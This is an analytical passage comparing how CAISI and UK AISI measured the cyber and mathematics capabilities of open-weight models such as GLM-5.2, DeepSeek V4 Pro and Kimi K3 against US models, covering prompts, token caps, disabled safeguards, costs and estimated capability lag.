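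CAISI kept the same ReAct scaffold and caps for GLM-5.2, but added a second reproduction check, on the mathematics test AIME 2026. It also used a prompt that Z.ai recommended for the mathematics benchmarks, and found that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2 scored between 95% and 99% on these tests. Without the prompt it would have scored roughly 86–94%, below every other model in CAISI's table. CAISI doesn't specify whether the other models got the same prompt. If they didn't, GLM-5.2 had a provider-optimised setting in a comparison that otherwise mostly used common settings, and that prompt determined its mathematics ranking.

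For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the closed US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. That was fair to both sides, because the open-weight models ran without such safeguards too. CAISI did not describe how it handled safeguards in its May evaluation of V4 Pro. If Opus 4.6 refused some of the hacking exercises, the true lag would be longer than CAISI estimated.

AISI's study is the best available check on whether the token budget distorts the measured lag. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When it raised the limit to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models, so the lag didn't noticeably change. This makes it less likely that CAISI's token caps account for much of V4 Pro's eight-month lag, at least in cyber.

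AISI says its setup probably understates the open-weight models' performance slightly, because it didn't specifically try to elicit their best performance. It doesn't describe how much effort it put into the closed models, so the effect on the lag is uncertain. V4 Pro's lag also looks longer than the headline range of four to seven months on The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company's network. There it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even when it was released. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations than short tasks.

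V4 Pro would look much better at equal cost. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones costs $1.19 with V4 Pro at DeepSeek's advertised price and about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, so one Opus attempt costs as much as about 71 with V4 Pro. CAISI found a smaller gap because it compared V4 Pro with a cheaper US model, GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, and the differences ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

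The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) does not give K3's lag behind US models in months. On The Last Ones, a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

K3's overall cyber rating is based on one benchmark, the 41-task ExploitBench, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited what the institutes could run. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Neither document explains the increase, which is about a third the size of K3's lead.
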